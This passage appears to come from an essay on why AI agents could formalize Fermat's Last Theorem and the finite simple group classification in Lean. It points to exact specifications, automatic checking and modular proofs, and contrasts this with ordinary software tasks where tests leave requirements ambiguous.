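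Lean can't verify an intermediate statement until someone proves it, so an agent could waste days trying to prove a false one. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. Lean can also accept a bogus proof, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed for the same theorem by exploiting a bug in versions up to 4.33.1. The bug has since been patched, and Anthropic had also run its proof through two independent checkers.

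The agents also had an exact description of what they had to produce. For the first Fermat run, people wrote only one line of Lean, which stated the theorem, and the agents had a published proof to follow. Axiom's agents started with a blueprint of the classification. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* reports a problem in one published argument, which the formalization avoids by taking a different route to the same result.

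Proofs are also unusually easy to divide. To use a theorem, an agent needs to know only what the theorem states, not how another agent proved it. Anthropic says most of its first Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Lean's main mathematical library would accept, but the proof is still valid. By contrast, users of an ordinary function may depend on its speed, security and effects on a database, and a programmer may have to change it later.

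Some software comes close to these conditions. For example, agents working on Carlini's C compiler could check it against GCC. But when the owner of an online shop asks an agent to include refunds in the monthly sales report, there is no finished report to compare with. A test can confirm that a refund appears in a particular month, but if the owner never said whether to count it in the month of the sale or the month of the refund, the agent can pass the test and still produce the wrong report.
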